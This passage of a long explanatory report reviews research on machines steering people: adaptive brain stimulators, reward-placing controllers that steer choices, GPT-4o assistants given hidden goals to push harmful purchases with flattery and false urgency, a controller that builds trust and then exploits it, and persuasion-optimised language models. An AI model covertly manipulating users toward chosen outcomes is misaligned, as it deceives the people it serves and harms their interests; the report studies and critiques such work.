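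According to NIH's *Self-adjusting brain pacemaker may help reduce Parkinson's disease symptoms* (2024), stimulation changed the patients' brain activity so much that the expected signal was no longer detectable, so the team first had to find a new marker. They used gamma rhythms that had synchronized with the stimulation and showed how strongly each patient's medication was acting. A marker that works in a brain without stimulation may therefore be useless once stimulation begins.

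Physics World's *Adaptive deep brain stimulation reduces Parkinson's disease symptoms* explains that the device reduced the current while the medication was active and raised it as the drug wore off. NIH's account wrongly reverses this. The patients alternated between adaptive and constant stimulation every two to seven days, for a total of about a month each. Their most bothersome symptom, usually slowness of movement, improved by roughly 50 percent with the adaptive version. Nobody told them which version was running, but three of the four could often guess because they felt better, so expectation may have made their symptom diaries more favorable. The team also used wearable sensors, which are less prone to this bias.

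This loop comes closer to control than the ones for mood because the stimulator compensates for how each dose of medication disturbs the patient's movement.

The pivotal trial of a commercial version, *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), enrolled 68 people who were stable on constant stimulation. It tested two rules for adjusting the current. The single-threshold rule moves the current between a low and a high level as the marker crosses the threshold. The two-threshold rule raises the current when the marker is above the upper threshold, lowers it when the marker is below the lower one, and otherwise keeps it where it is.

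Participants could meet the trial's modest goal even if they lost up to two hours a day of good symptom control compared with constant stimulation. The researchers set that limit after the trial had begun. With two thresholds, 91 percent of participants met the goal, compared with 79 percent with one. The single-threshold rule also used 15 percent less electrical energy. Only exploratory analyses suggested that adaptive stimulation gave people more hours of good symptom control than constant stimulation, so the trial mainly shows that most patients can switch without losing much symptom control.

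Medtronic (2025), which makes the device, announced US approval on 24 February 2025. Two days later, AJMC (2025) reported that the system was available in Europe and that selected American health systems were starting to program it for patients. By June 2026, it was part of routine clinical practice, according to *Adaptive deep brain stimulation in Parkinson disease* (Florin and Kühn, 2026).

According to Medtronic's summary of the trial, 98 percent of participants preferred adaptive to constant stimulation after 30 days. Medtronic makes the device, and the participants knew they had moved to a new treatment. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Busch, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025), a small study in Berlin, six of eight patients chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. The clinicians had trouble choosing markers and thresholds. In some cases the device followed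 its rule correctly but adjusted stimulation wrongly, because it was responding to electrical artefacts in the recordings rather than to the symptom.

### What a current cannot write

None of these trials put a particular thought into anyone's mind. In *Aren't you worried about mind control?*, the bioengineer Takashi Kozai (2026) argues that current technology can't do this. Kozai compares the brain to an office building where requests normally go from one office to another that can handle them. Stimulation is more like electrifying the wiring in the walls, which makes the lights flicker in every office on the circuit but doesn't let anyone work out who requested what.

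Artificial touch and vision support the comparison. When researchers stimulate the hand area of the cortex, one electrode may produce a buzz, its neighbour a tap and another a feeling of cold. Researchers can only find out which by asking the person. In the visual cortex, each electrode produces a spot of light or a dark patch, and the spots don't combine to form a face.

Kozai describes some of the limits of electrical stimulation in *We Learned to Read. We Never Learned to Write* (2026). Current excites fibres that merely pass the electrode, so a stronger pulse activates different cells as well as more of them. Faster pulses can backfire because cells that inhibit others keep up with more than 100 pulses per second, while cells that excite others fail to keep up beyond around 15 to 20. The sensation also fades within about a minute of continuous stimulation. Better patterns do help, since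 people recognise shapes much more easily when the electrodes trace an outline in sequence than when they all fire together.

The office comparison does not fully apply to Salzman's monkeys. Stimulation could signal simply "up" or "down" because the cells around the electrode already shared a preferred direction. Nobody has found a comparable cluster for a belief, and Kozai estimates that covering every sense in detail would take millions of electrodes, which would not fit in the skull.

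Kozai concludes from all this that mind control is impossible with such rudimentary engineering. That goes too far if mind control includes changing mood, impulse and effort, because stimulation can change these without conveying a message. To make someone calmer, a designer only needs a site where current has that effect, and researchers in San Francisco found such sites by stimulating different places and asking the patient how it felt. Kozai is right that they couldn't have predicted the feeling, but a closed-loop system only needs to measure the result. Basu and colleagues cite another group's closed-loop control of impulsivity, which has moved into clinical trials.

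Fading may also be less of an obstacle for mood. Scangos and colleagues suspect that constant current loses its immediate effect on depression, but that short bursts triggered only when needed can produce it repeatedly.

A change in mood could presumably alter what a person thinks about, buys or agrees to. The depression and attention trials didn't measure this, so they don't show how large such changes are or whether anyone could direct them toward a chosen outcome. The patients had also volunteered for the change, so we don't know from these trials whether a stimulator could keep someone cheerful who was determined to stay angry. It is hard to imagine an ethical trial that would test this.

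### Two-way implants in late 2026

Implants that record brain activity and stimulate the brain are in ordinary medical use for epilepsy and Parkinson's disease. The epilepsy device detects abnormal activity and delivers a pulse to stop a seizure from developing. *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Neuromodulation Across Neurological Disorders*, a recent review, reports that seizures fell by about 44 percent in the first year and by a median of about 75 percent by the ninth. Part of the later gain may come from changes in medication, or from patients with poor results leaving the study.

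Medtronic calls its Parkinson's system the largest commercial launch of brain-computer interface technology ever. That claim depends on a broad definition of brain-computer interface, since the implant uses brain activity to change its own settings and doesn't produce commands or text for the patient.

Two-way implants for psychiatric conditions are still experimental. UCSF's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Bipolar Depression* describes the San Francisco group's second trial as a feasibility study using the same epilepsy device. According to Inside BCI, the company behind DeepAxtiv plans a 2027 start for the trials it needs for registration in China. The American company Motif Neurotech received permission in April 2026 for a first trial of a millimetre-scale stimulator for depression.

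Devices meant to supply sensory information are further behind. Kozai mentions a team in Chicago that has implanted 400 electrodes in one person, and a blind participant in Spain who could pick out letters and the edges of objects. Neuralink's visual implant, Blindsight, has a US designation meant to speed up its review, but as of late September 2026 the company had not implanted it in anyone.

Safety is hard to compare across these devices. Tu (2026) reviewed implanted brain-computer interfaces and found that patient groups were small, the same patients sometimes appeared in more than one study, long-term monitoring was incomplete, and there was little information from devices that surgeons had removed. The review treats stimulation as a separate exposure from the surgery and the hardware, and it counts losing a function that a participant has come to depend on as a harm.

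## Experiments that steer choices and beliefs

A machine can steer people's decisions without electrodes by controlling the rewards, advice or suggestions they receive. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) showed this most clearly in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained a neural network to imitate people, trained a second system to steer the first, and then used both on new people.

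### Practising on an imitation

Their first task was a simple game of 100 rounds. In each round, a person chose the left or right square on a screen, and a smiling or sad face showed whether the choice had earned a reward. To build the imitation, the researchers used the choices of 484 people who had played the game in an earlier study. They trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal state forward from one round to the next:

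new state = f(old state, last choice, last reward)

The network converted each new state into a probability of choosing each square. According to the paper's *Supplementary Information*, it had only ten units, so its state was a list of ten numbers.

The researchers then froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train a controller, which they call an "adversary". Before each round, the controller decided which squares would carry a reward. It scored a point whenever the frozen network chose a target square that the researchers had picked in advance. To prevent the controller from rewarding only the target, they required it to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so someone who pressed the same square throughout would have earned 25 rewards, whichever square it was.

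Finally, 157 new people played. The network now updated its state from each person's choices and rewards instead of making its own choices, and the controller used that state to place the next rewards. In this closed loop, the network's internal state served as a running estimate of what the person had learned. People chose the target 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent that equal rewards might suggest. The imitation had chosen it 76.4 percent of the time, so real people were somewhat harder to steer.

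### When the rewards arrived

The controller's advantage came from timing. In simulations, it began by rewarding the target square several times in a row. Once the player had settled on that square, the controller placed the other square's rewards on rounds when the player was unlikely to choose it, so they went unseen. The controller also rewarded the target less often, which saved rewards for later, and briefly rewarded it more often again if the player strayed.

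Some players tended to try the other square once and then return to the target. For them, the controller put a reward on the other square right after an unsuccessful try, when they were about to leave it.

If the rewards had fallen at random, each square would have given a reward on about a quarter of the tries, so someone who chose the other square 30 times would have found seven or eight of its 25 rewards. The controller hid most of these, which made that square seem worse than it was.

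The controllers steered choices better when they were trained on an accurate model of the player. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a controller against Q-learning, and it got that algorithm to choose the target 73.4 percent of the time. Against the imitation of people, the same controller's rate was only 58.1 percent. The controller trained on the human imitation did similarly badly against Q-learning, at 55.2 percent.

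It is less clear how much the live tracking added. No group received rewards placed at random, or rewards the controller had chosen for someone else. A fixed schedule that opened with a run of rewards on the target might have produced part of the effect. Comparing such a schedule with live tracking would show whether the machine had to follow each person or could rely on how people generally behave.

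### Mistakes and fairness

In the second task, the controller used only general knowledge to make people err more often. Over 350 trials, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The controller could change the order of the shapes but not how many there were of each. It was open loop, meaning it received no information about the person's responses. The 139 people who saw its sequence made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw a random order.

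The researchers had trained the controller on a model that imitated 770 people. It placed more of the rare shapes late in the task, when people were more likely to make mistakes, but it had to spread them out because people could have stayed alert for a short cluster at the end. The effect was small, at two extra errors, but the controller produced it without measuring anyone's performance.

The third task was a ten-round investment game, again with a closed loop. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and chose how much to invest with the machine. The researchers tripled the investment, and the machine decided what share to return. They used a single imitation, based on 232 people, to train one controller to maximise its own earnings and another to make the two sides' total earnings as equal as possible.

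The selfish controller, which played 209 people, repaid generously at first to build trust, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The fair controller played 155 people. If someone invested 10 units, it could return about a third of the resulting 30, leaving each side with 20. It could not equalise the two sides' earnings when the person invested fewer than five units, because the person would have more even if the machine kept everything. It therefore also used high early repayments to encourage investment.

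This task changes little besides the machine's target. The selfish controller earned more, and the fair one produced a smaller gap in earnings. Part of that difference came directly from the machine's repayments, so comparing earnings alone would overstate how much it influenced people. Better evidence of its influence is that people who played the fair controller invested more as the game went on. The researchers had chosen the fair target too, so those people were also steered, though toward an outcome they might have welcomed.

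### Looking for steering in behaviour logs

*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reanalysed the choice task and the shape task using networks with only four internal units, small enough to map the points where a person's preferences settle. *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already applied small networks to human choices in this way.

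A resting point is easiest to see in a simple rule. Let L be the log-odds of choosing an option, so that zero means an even chance. Suppose that each unrewarded choice changes L to

0.8L − 0.048

After many unrewarded choices, L settles at −0.24, because 0.8 × (−0.24) − 0.048 is again −0.24. This corresponds to a 44 percent chance of choosing the option. If the last term were +0.222 instead, L would settle at +1.11, or about 75 percent. The rule is invented, but George and colleagues found these two resting points, the first without the controller and the second with it. If positive values favour the target, people under the controller's influence tended to return to the target even when choosing it was no longer rewarded.

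They conclude that the controller reshapes the whole pattern of a person's decisions, not just individual choices. But the controller gave people an unusual mixture of rewards, so a small network fitted to their choices might find a different resting point even if nobody's way of learning had changed. Researchers could check this by fitting the network to the choices of simulated learners whose rules stay fixed. If the resting point still moved, the shift seen in people would partly reflect the reward schedule.

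The paper also reports that a person's initial resting point predicts how susceptible they are, with a correlation of −0.60. About 36 percent of people resisted, and they had been nearly indifferent between the options at the start. Such a prediction would be equally useful for protecting people and for choosing whom to target. But if susceptibility means the change from the starting point, some negative correlation is almost guaranteed, because underestimating the starting point makes the later rise look larger. The reported slope of −0.86 is close to the −1 expected if final resting points were unrelated to starting ones. A stronger test would estimate the starting point twice from separate choices, using one estimate to make the prediction and the other to calculate the change.

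George and colleagues propose using the method as an audit. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's log, calculate the resting point after an unrewarded choice, and flag users who had drifted outside the natural range.

The auditor would need a record of every choice, the alternatives offered and what followed. Keeping this record is simple in a game with two squares and a smiling face. On a video feed, someone would have to decide what counts as an option and whether a half-watched video is a reward. The auditor would also need enough choices from each user to estimate the resting point reliably.

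The natural range is probably the hardest requirement to meet, because it has to come from people whom nobody is steering. A company that has always ranked its feed for engagement has no such group unless it gives some users a feed with a different target or no target. A threshold that flagged the most extreme 1 percent of unsteered people would also falsely flag 10,000 in every million. The audit might therefore work better for comparing large groups than for telling one user that a feed has steered them.

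### Assistants with a hidden goal

A machine that can use language can steer people in far more ways than one that can only place rewards. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The neutral assistant was instructed to benefit the user. The second had a hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option, and the third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery and false urgency.

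Each participant considered three hypothetical situations involving either purchases or emotional problems. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For example, someone choosing a fitness tracker might see a suitable product, one that probably did not exist, one over budget and one with hidden subscription costs. Participants rated all four options out of ten, talked with the assistant for at least ten turns and rated them again. The experiment took about an hour.

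| Decisions | Assistant | Shifted to a harmful option | Shifted toward the good option | Average rating of the promoted option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 5.5 to 5.7 |
| Financial | Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 5.5 to 7.0 |
| Financial | Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 5.9 to 7.6 |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 6.1 to 5.8 |
| Emotional | Hidden goal | 42.3% | 11.7% | 5.8 to 7.2 |
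| Emotional | Hidden goal and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 6.0 to 6.6 |

These percentages come from the paper's detailed results. Its abstract gives a higher rate of harmful financial shifts for the neutral assistant, 35.8 percent.

The ratings of the promoted option measure steering most directly, because the "harmful" shifts include moves from one harmful option to another. These ratings rose by about one and a half points with the assistant that had only a hidden goal. With the neutral assistant, they either barely rose or fell slightly. Adding the list of tactics made no reliable difference to people's choices. A company would apparently not need expertise in psychology to steer customers this way, since a capable model could work out how to pursue the goal.

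The experiment had no group that rated the options twice without talking to an assistant. The neutral assistant helped many people find the good option, so the gap between the groups combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. A person deciding whether to use an assistant would want to know the two effects separately.

The researchers also gave every assistant the participant's personality scores, so it isn't clear whether tailoring helped. Their main tests treated the 699 decisions as independent, although each person made three. A further analysis that allowed for this still found a clear effect.

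In this trial, the hidden goal came from the researchers' instructions. Williams and colleagues trained models on simulated users' ratings, and those models learned harmful behaviour without such instructions.

### Picking up a machine's bias

A machine can also influence its users' judgement without being given a target to steer them toward. Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran a series of experiments with 1,401 people in total, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53 percent of the time.

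The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on those answers. On new sets, it answered "sad" 65 percent of the time. The same kind of network showed no bias when they trained it on the correct answers, so the bias came from the human data. People's answers were noisy, and when a picture does little to predict the answer, a network can improve its score by favouring the more common one. When they trained the network on random answers, 53 percent of which were "sad", it answered "sad" every time.

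New participants first judged the faces without the network. They then saw the network's answer after each of their own judgements and could change their minds. The important measure was their initial answer for each set of faces, before they saw the network's. The share of initial answers that were "sad" rose from 49.9 percent to an average of 56.3 percent over 300 trials, and reached 61.4 percent in the last block.

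To find out why, Glickman and Sharot varied the source of the answers and what they told people about that source, with 50 people in each group.

| Source of the answers | What people were told | Rise in "sad" answers | Changed their mind after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points | 32.7% |
| AI | Another person | 3.9 points | 16.8% |
| Other people | AI | 2.5 points | 31.8% |
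| Other people | Another person | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11.3% |

The label strongly affected whether people changed an answer on the spot. Both the label and the network's stronger bias contributed to the slower change in people's own judgements.

The experiment completed only one pass of what the authors call a feedback loop, from people to a network to other people. They did not retrain the network on the second group's more biased answers, so they did not test whether the bias would keep growing. The network's answers also did not depend on participants' responses. In this report's terms, this was influence rather than steering, because nobody had selected the answers to make people see sadness.

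A deliberately biased algorithm had a smaller effect in another task. People estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, and the algorithm's estimates were about 25 points too high. Among 120 people, the average overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7 after 30 trials with this algorithm. In a longer version with 50 people, the bias kept growing over the five blocks and reached about 5 points, still only a fraction of the algorithm's error. An accurate algorithm reduced people's errors, so learning from a machine can also help them.

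The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85 percent of the results showed white men. People picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32.4 percent of trials before viewing sets of these images for a second and a half at a time, and in 38.2 percent afterwards. A comparison group, which saw abstract patterns instead, showed no significant change.

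### Suggestions and arguments

Writing assistants can influence people's opinions as they write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had configured to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts, according to 500 independent judges, and shifted their answers to a survey immediately afterwards.

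*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this might happen. Writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had chosen which ideas they considered, much as a menu can steer people by leaving options out. The study was not designed to show causation, so it supports this explanation but does not establish it.

Much larger experiments have tested open political argument. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that tried to persuade them, then rated their agreement again. In a typical condition, they moved about 9 points more than people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimate that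 combining the best model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points.

One of their training methods is close to what Dezfouli and colleagues did with rewards. Using more than 56,000 conversations, they trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's belief. At every turn, the assistant generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased the persuasive effect of open models, which anyone can download and modify, by 2.3 points from a baseline of 7.3. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies varied less.

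The selection used what the person had already said, so the machine could adapt during the conversation. But nobody measured belief until the conversation was over, so the machine relied on a prediction of its own success. A system that asked people to rate their belief after every few messages could correct its predictions, but this experiment does not show how much more persuasive that would make it.

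Information mattered more than personal tailoring. Giving the models details about the person added less than half a point on average. Telling them to use facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 with a simple instruction to be persuasive. It also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time under these instructions, compared with 78 percent under others.

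The extra persuasion seems to have come from how many claims the models made and how relevant they appeared, rather than from falsehoods. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Making more claims probably also led the models to make more mistakes.

This ability may help machines outperform people at persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which people's beliefs about trivia answers moved by 17 percentage points after talking with an AI system and by 9 after talking with another person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) extended the comparison to expert persuaders in four experiments, without telling participants whether their partner was human. The experts could not paste text or type while waiting for a reply, so they had to write each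 message on the spot. The machine's advantage in speed might matter less in a speech or a prepared leaflet.

### Whether people are simply updating on evidence

People can sensibly change their minds when they learn something new, so a shift in belief does not prove manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues connect their results to a "quasi-Bayesian" account of persuasion, in which people move toward the information they receive, roughly as a rational learner would. Glickman and Sharot note that learning from an AI system can be rational for someone who thinks the system is better at the task.

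Their own figures allow a rough check. The first group judged the faces correctly 63 percent of the time, and the network was correct 66 percent of the time. If a person and the network make independent mistakes at these rates, then the network is right in a disagreement with probability

(0.66 × 0.37) / (0.66 × 0.37 + 0.34 × 0.63) ≈ 0.53

Participants changed their answer in only a third of disagreements, so by this measure they did not defer to the network too often.

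Someone who knew about the network's bias would have been readier to switch to "happy". The network's overall figures imply that it answered "sad" for about 81 percent of the sad sets and 49 percent of the happy ones, so an answer of "happy" was more informative. When it disagreed with a participant, it would have been right about 61 percent of the time if it answered "happy", compared with 49 percent if it answered "sad". Participants' own judgements nevertheless drifted toward "sad". Their learning may have been reasonable given what they knew, but it still made them less accurate judges of the faces.

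The people in the game with two squares were in a similar position. Every reward they saw was real, and the target square did give rewards more often when they tried it. Dezfouli and colleagues describe such vulnerabilities as related to cognitive biases, but even an ideal learner could go wrong by assuming that the rewards did not depend on its own recent choices. That assumption is reasonable in most of life. Whether a tree has fruit, for example, does not depend on whether someone is about to look.

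Even if rational updating explains how a machine steers someone, the steering may still be harmful. A rational person would give evidence less weight if they knew a machine had selected it for its effect. The important comparison is between what people conclude and what they would have concluded had they known how the machine chose the evidence.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) compared people who received a general warning before a persuasive conversation with people who received none. In one of its studies, another group also learned the assistant's specific motives. The protection it reports suggests that AI persuasion works partly because people don't consider why the assistant is making its case. But a warning might also make people dismiss good arguments, so a smaller shift in opinion doesn't necessarily mean better judgement.

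### Small stakes and short sessions

Most of these choices had low stakes for the people making them. Dezfouli and colleagues paid participants 40 cents, plus one cent for each smiling face or unit of money. A person with no reason to care which square they press may be easier to steer than one choosing a mortgage. Sabour and colleagues used situations that sound more serious, but participants were spending an imaginary person's money on unbranded products. Someone buying a real fitness tracker could check reviews, ask a friend or wait a week.

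Ethical safeguards may also have reduced some of the measured effects. The same trial excluded people who reported physical or mental illness, so it can't show how a manipulative assistant would affect someone who turned to it while depressed.

Paid participants may also try to give the answers they think researchers want. This is a bigger problem for ratings after a conversation than for errors in the shape task, which people were trying to avoid. In the political experiments, people could leave after two turns and still receive their fixed payment, but they stayed for an average of seven. This suggests they were interested in the conversation, but it doesn't show that they would act on it.

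*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier experiments on manipulation generally measured beliefs, not behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both. After talking with an AI system, participants could sign in support of a political cause, and the conversations had sizable effects on whether they did. This weakens the objection that people only change their survey answers to please the researcher. But signing takes a few seconds, so the experiment doesn't show whether such conversations would also affect decisions that require money, effort or a public commitment.

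There is also little evidence about how long these effects last. The reward game lasted 100 rounds, and the sessions with the manipulative assistants lasted about an hour. Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the bias persisted after people stopped seeing the network's answers. None of these experiments could detect a slow shift in preferences or show whether a change had faded by the next morning.

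Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained. The model in that test had an initial effect of about 9 points, so three or four points remained from a single conversation. We can't infer from this what daily conversations would do. Repeated arguments might add up, or people might become bored with them, hear the other side, or learn to expect attempts to persuade them.

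## Whether people can tell that a machine is steering them

Someone who notices that a machine is steering them can resist it, switch it off or complain. Researchers find it hard to tell whether people notice this in a feed or a chat, because nobody knows exactly what those people would have done alone. Brain-computer interfaces make the comparison easier, because the experimenter can record the commands decoded from a person's brain activity, secretly change how the machine carries them out, and then ask whether the person felt in control.

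### Measuring the feeling of control

The sense of agency is the feeling of being the author of an action. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people, after a movement, whether they felt they were controlling it, or to have them rate their control on a scale. Their answers may reflect reasoning as well as feeling, since someone who knows that a machine is unreliable may rate their control as low regardless of what they felt.

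Another measure uses people's perception of time. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) describes the original version, in which people watch a fast-moving clock hand, press a key and hear a tone a moment later. They then report where the hand stood at the press and at the tone. After a voluntary press, the reported times are closer together than the actual times, so a gap of 250 milliseconds might seem like 200. Researchers call this shortening "intentional binding". After an involuntary movement, the gap seems longer than it was. In newer versions, people estimate the gap directly.

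People don't know what their estimates are used to measure, so they can't easily adjust them to please the experimenter. The shortening may come from the intention to act, but it may also come from a general tendency to place causes and effects close together in time. In that case, a machine's key press would produce it too, as long as people believed that the press caused the tone.

Limerick and colleagues describe results that neither explanation easily accounts for. In one experiment, people shared a task with a hidden partner. The gap shrank with a human partner regardless of who had caused the tone, but it didn't shrink with a computer partner, even when people knew that they had caused the tone themselves. Both explanations predict a shorter gap in that case, because people intended the press and it caused the tone. In another experiment, where a tone usually followed the press, the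 effect appeared even on trials without a tone, so a strong expectation was enough to produce it.

### When the screen disagrees with the brain

In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) tested 15 healthy people who moved a cursor left or right by imagining clasping the left or right hand. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity, and software decoded the direction. Participants first had to train until the software read the direction correctly more than 75 percent of the time and they said they felt able to move the cursor. The team dismissed anyone who still couldn't do this after five rounds, so the results only describe people who could use the interface well and felt that they could.

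In the main experiment, a cue told people which hand to imagine moving, and the researchers interfered with the signal between the decoder and the screen. After each trial, people said whether they had felt in control of the cursor.

| What moved the cursor | People tested | Said they felt in control |
|---|---|---|
| Their decoded brain activity, without added delay | 8 | 84% |
| The same, delayed by 3.75 seconds | 8 | 58% |
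| The same, with left and right reversed | 8 | 20 to 34%, depending on delay |
| A random program | 15 | 39% |

The reversed cursor depended entirely on the person's brain activity, since it went right whenever the decoder read "left", but people claimed control of it slightly less often than of the random cursor, which their brain activity didn't affect. Their answers depended on how much of the time the cursor moved in the direction of the cue. Whatever was moving it, people were as likely to say they were in control as not when it followed the cue for between 62 and 68 percent of a trial.

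Interference could therefore make people feel more in control. Suppose the decoder reads someone's intention correctly for only 30 percent of a trial. Without interference, the cursor mostly moves the wrong way, and the person probably says they didn't control it. If the interference reverses left and right, the cursor moves the intended way 70 percent of the time, and the person is slightly more likely than not to say they controlled it. After Evans and colleagues accounted for what people saw, decoding accuracy explained only 0.07 percent of the remaining variation in people's answers.

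This was a reasonable way to judge, because an imagined movement produces no sensation in the muscles or skin, and people had little besides the screen to go on. They also tolerated delays of up to a second, whereas delays of 150 to 300 milliseconds can disturb the feeling of control over an ordinary hand movement. Even the sensations of a real movement provide only a loose check on what the screen shows. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment in which people moving a cursor with a joystick attributed its path to someone else only when it deviated from their own movement by more than 50 degrees.

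A machine working toward a person's goal could apparently do much of the task without the person noticing. People would be more likely to notice a machine working against their goal, as long as they had a definite goal and could see the result. In this experiment, the cue gave people a goal, but someone scrolling through a feed often doesn't have one.

### A robotic hand that people weren't misled about

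Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*. Their participants imagined moving their right hand to make a robotic hand on the table press a key, which triggered a tone. In the first study, they analysed data from 27 of the 30 participants, excluding three who had tensed their muscles. For the second, they trained 30 new people over two days.

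Nobody told the participants how accurately the software decoded their imagined movements, but those with more accurate decoding rated their control higher. Accuracy accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in these ratings in the first study and 9 percent in the second. Caspar and colleagues suggest that people's sense of agency over such machines may not be illusory.

But their software always passed on what it had decoded. When the decoding was good, people saw the robotic hand move when they wanted it to, and that alone could have made them feel more in control. The same people might still have felt in control of a cursor that somebody had tampered with.

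The timing results were ambiguous. In the first study, people's estimates of the gap between key press and tone were about the same, on average, whether they used their own finger or the robotic hand. But the estimates differed in opposite directions at the shortest and longest gaps. For the shortest gap, people estimated 210 milliseconds with their own hand and 290 with the robotic one. For the longest, they estimated 624 and 541. Estimates with the robotic hand were thus closer to the middle of the range, as they would be if people were less sure and guessed more. Participants always used the robotic hand second and found it much more tiring, which could have had this effect. The similar averages are therefore weak evidence that pressing a key with the robotic hand felt like pressing it with their own.

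In the second study, people gave slightly shorter estimates when they felt more in control, but this accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation between trials. Neither study included movements that the person hadn't willed, so we can't tell whether the gap shrank at all. Nierula and colleagues did include a passive comparison, using a virtual arm. People felt a sense of agency when they controlled the arm through a brain-computer interface, and felt it most strongly when they controlled it by imagining the movement.

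### A feeling that starts before the movement

A person's sense of controlling a movement may depend partly on the state of their brain before the movement begins. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025) starts with recordings from a 27-year-old man with paralysed hands. An implant with 96 electrodes in his motor cortex detected which of four hand movements he was attempting, and a sleeve of electrodes stimulated his forearm muscles to perform it. A screen hid his hand and showed a virtual one. The researchers could make the real hand, the virtual hand or both do the opposite of what he had attempted.

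He consistently said that he had generated the movement when both hands followed his command, and that he hadn't when both did the opposite. When only one hand followed it, his answers varied, and a brain rhythm of about eight cycles per second helped to predict them. The prediction relied on the rhythm's phase, the point the wave had reached in its cycle, about a quarter of a second before the hand moved. The rhythm's strength made no detectable difference.

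In a second experiment, the man watched a clock and reported when his hand had moved. He typically judged that willed movements happened 498 milliseconds earlier than they did, and that movements the machine triggered at random happened 384 milliseconds earlier. The phase of the rhythm was related to his timing judgments only for the willed movements. These results support the view that the timing measure responds to intention, but they come from one man, and Bertoni and colleagues think the measure still needs validation.

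They then found a similar pattern in 30 healthy people, who imagined squeezing their right hand to make a virtual hand close. In 200 of the 300 trials, the interface was a sham, and the virtual hand closed after a random delay of 3 to 5.5 seconds, whatever the person's brain was doing. On a scale from 1 to 9, people rated their control at 5.75 on average in the sham trials and 5.57 in the real ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. When the researchers revealed the sham at the end, all 30 people said they hadn't been aware of it.

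The design made the sham easy to believe. The real interface took several seconds to respond, so the sham's random delay seemed normal, and participants had already seen the interface work during training. A faster interface would probably be harder to fake. The comparison is also imperfect because a cue started each sham trial, while participants chose when to start the real ones.

Nobody altered the rhythm to see whether the feeling changed, so the rhythm may not cause the feeling. If it does, a two-way implant could in principle change how much control people feel they have without changing how much they actually have.

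### Help that changes the command

Outside such experiments, a machine more often changes a person's command in order to help. Under shared control, the final action combines the person's command with the machine's own estimate of what to do. The simplest version is a weighted average:

final movement = (1 − α) × person's command + α × machine's command

The machine's share of the command, α, ranges from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the machine does. Suppose a person directs a cursor straight up while the machine directs it to the right at the same speed. With α at 0.5, the cursor moves 45 degrees away from the direction the person intended. People in the joystick experiment stopped regarding the movement as their own at 50 degrees, so a machine might supply half of the command without the user suspecting it.

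Many systems share control in cruder ways. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* found that 18 of the papers it covered, or 27 percent, explicitly discussed shared control. The systems in those papers used it mainly for emergency stops, obstacle avoidance and partly automatic navigation.

UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes an interface, built by Johannes Lee and colleagues, that records brain activity from the scalp. An AI "copilot" infers what the user is trying to do and helps move a cursor or a robotic arm. The paper's abstract, quoted in Special Education Today, reports that the copilot made one participant with paralysis 3.9 times as successful at hitting targets with the cursor. The participant could also use the arm to move blocks to random locations, which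 was impossible without the copilot.

A copilot that knew where every target was could hit some of them without any brain signal, so a higher hit rate doesn't show how much the person contributed. Feeding the copilot random signals would show how many targets it can hit alone, and the rest would depend on the person. If people judge their control mainly by what they see, as Evans and colleagues found, users would struggle to tell the copilot's contribution from their own.

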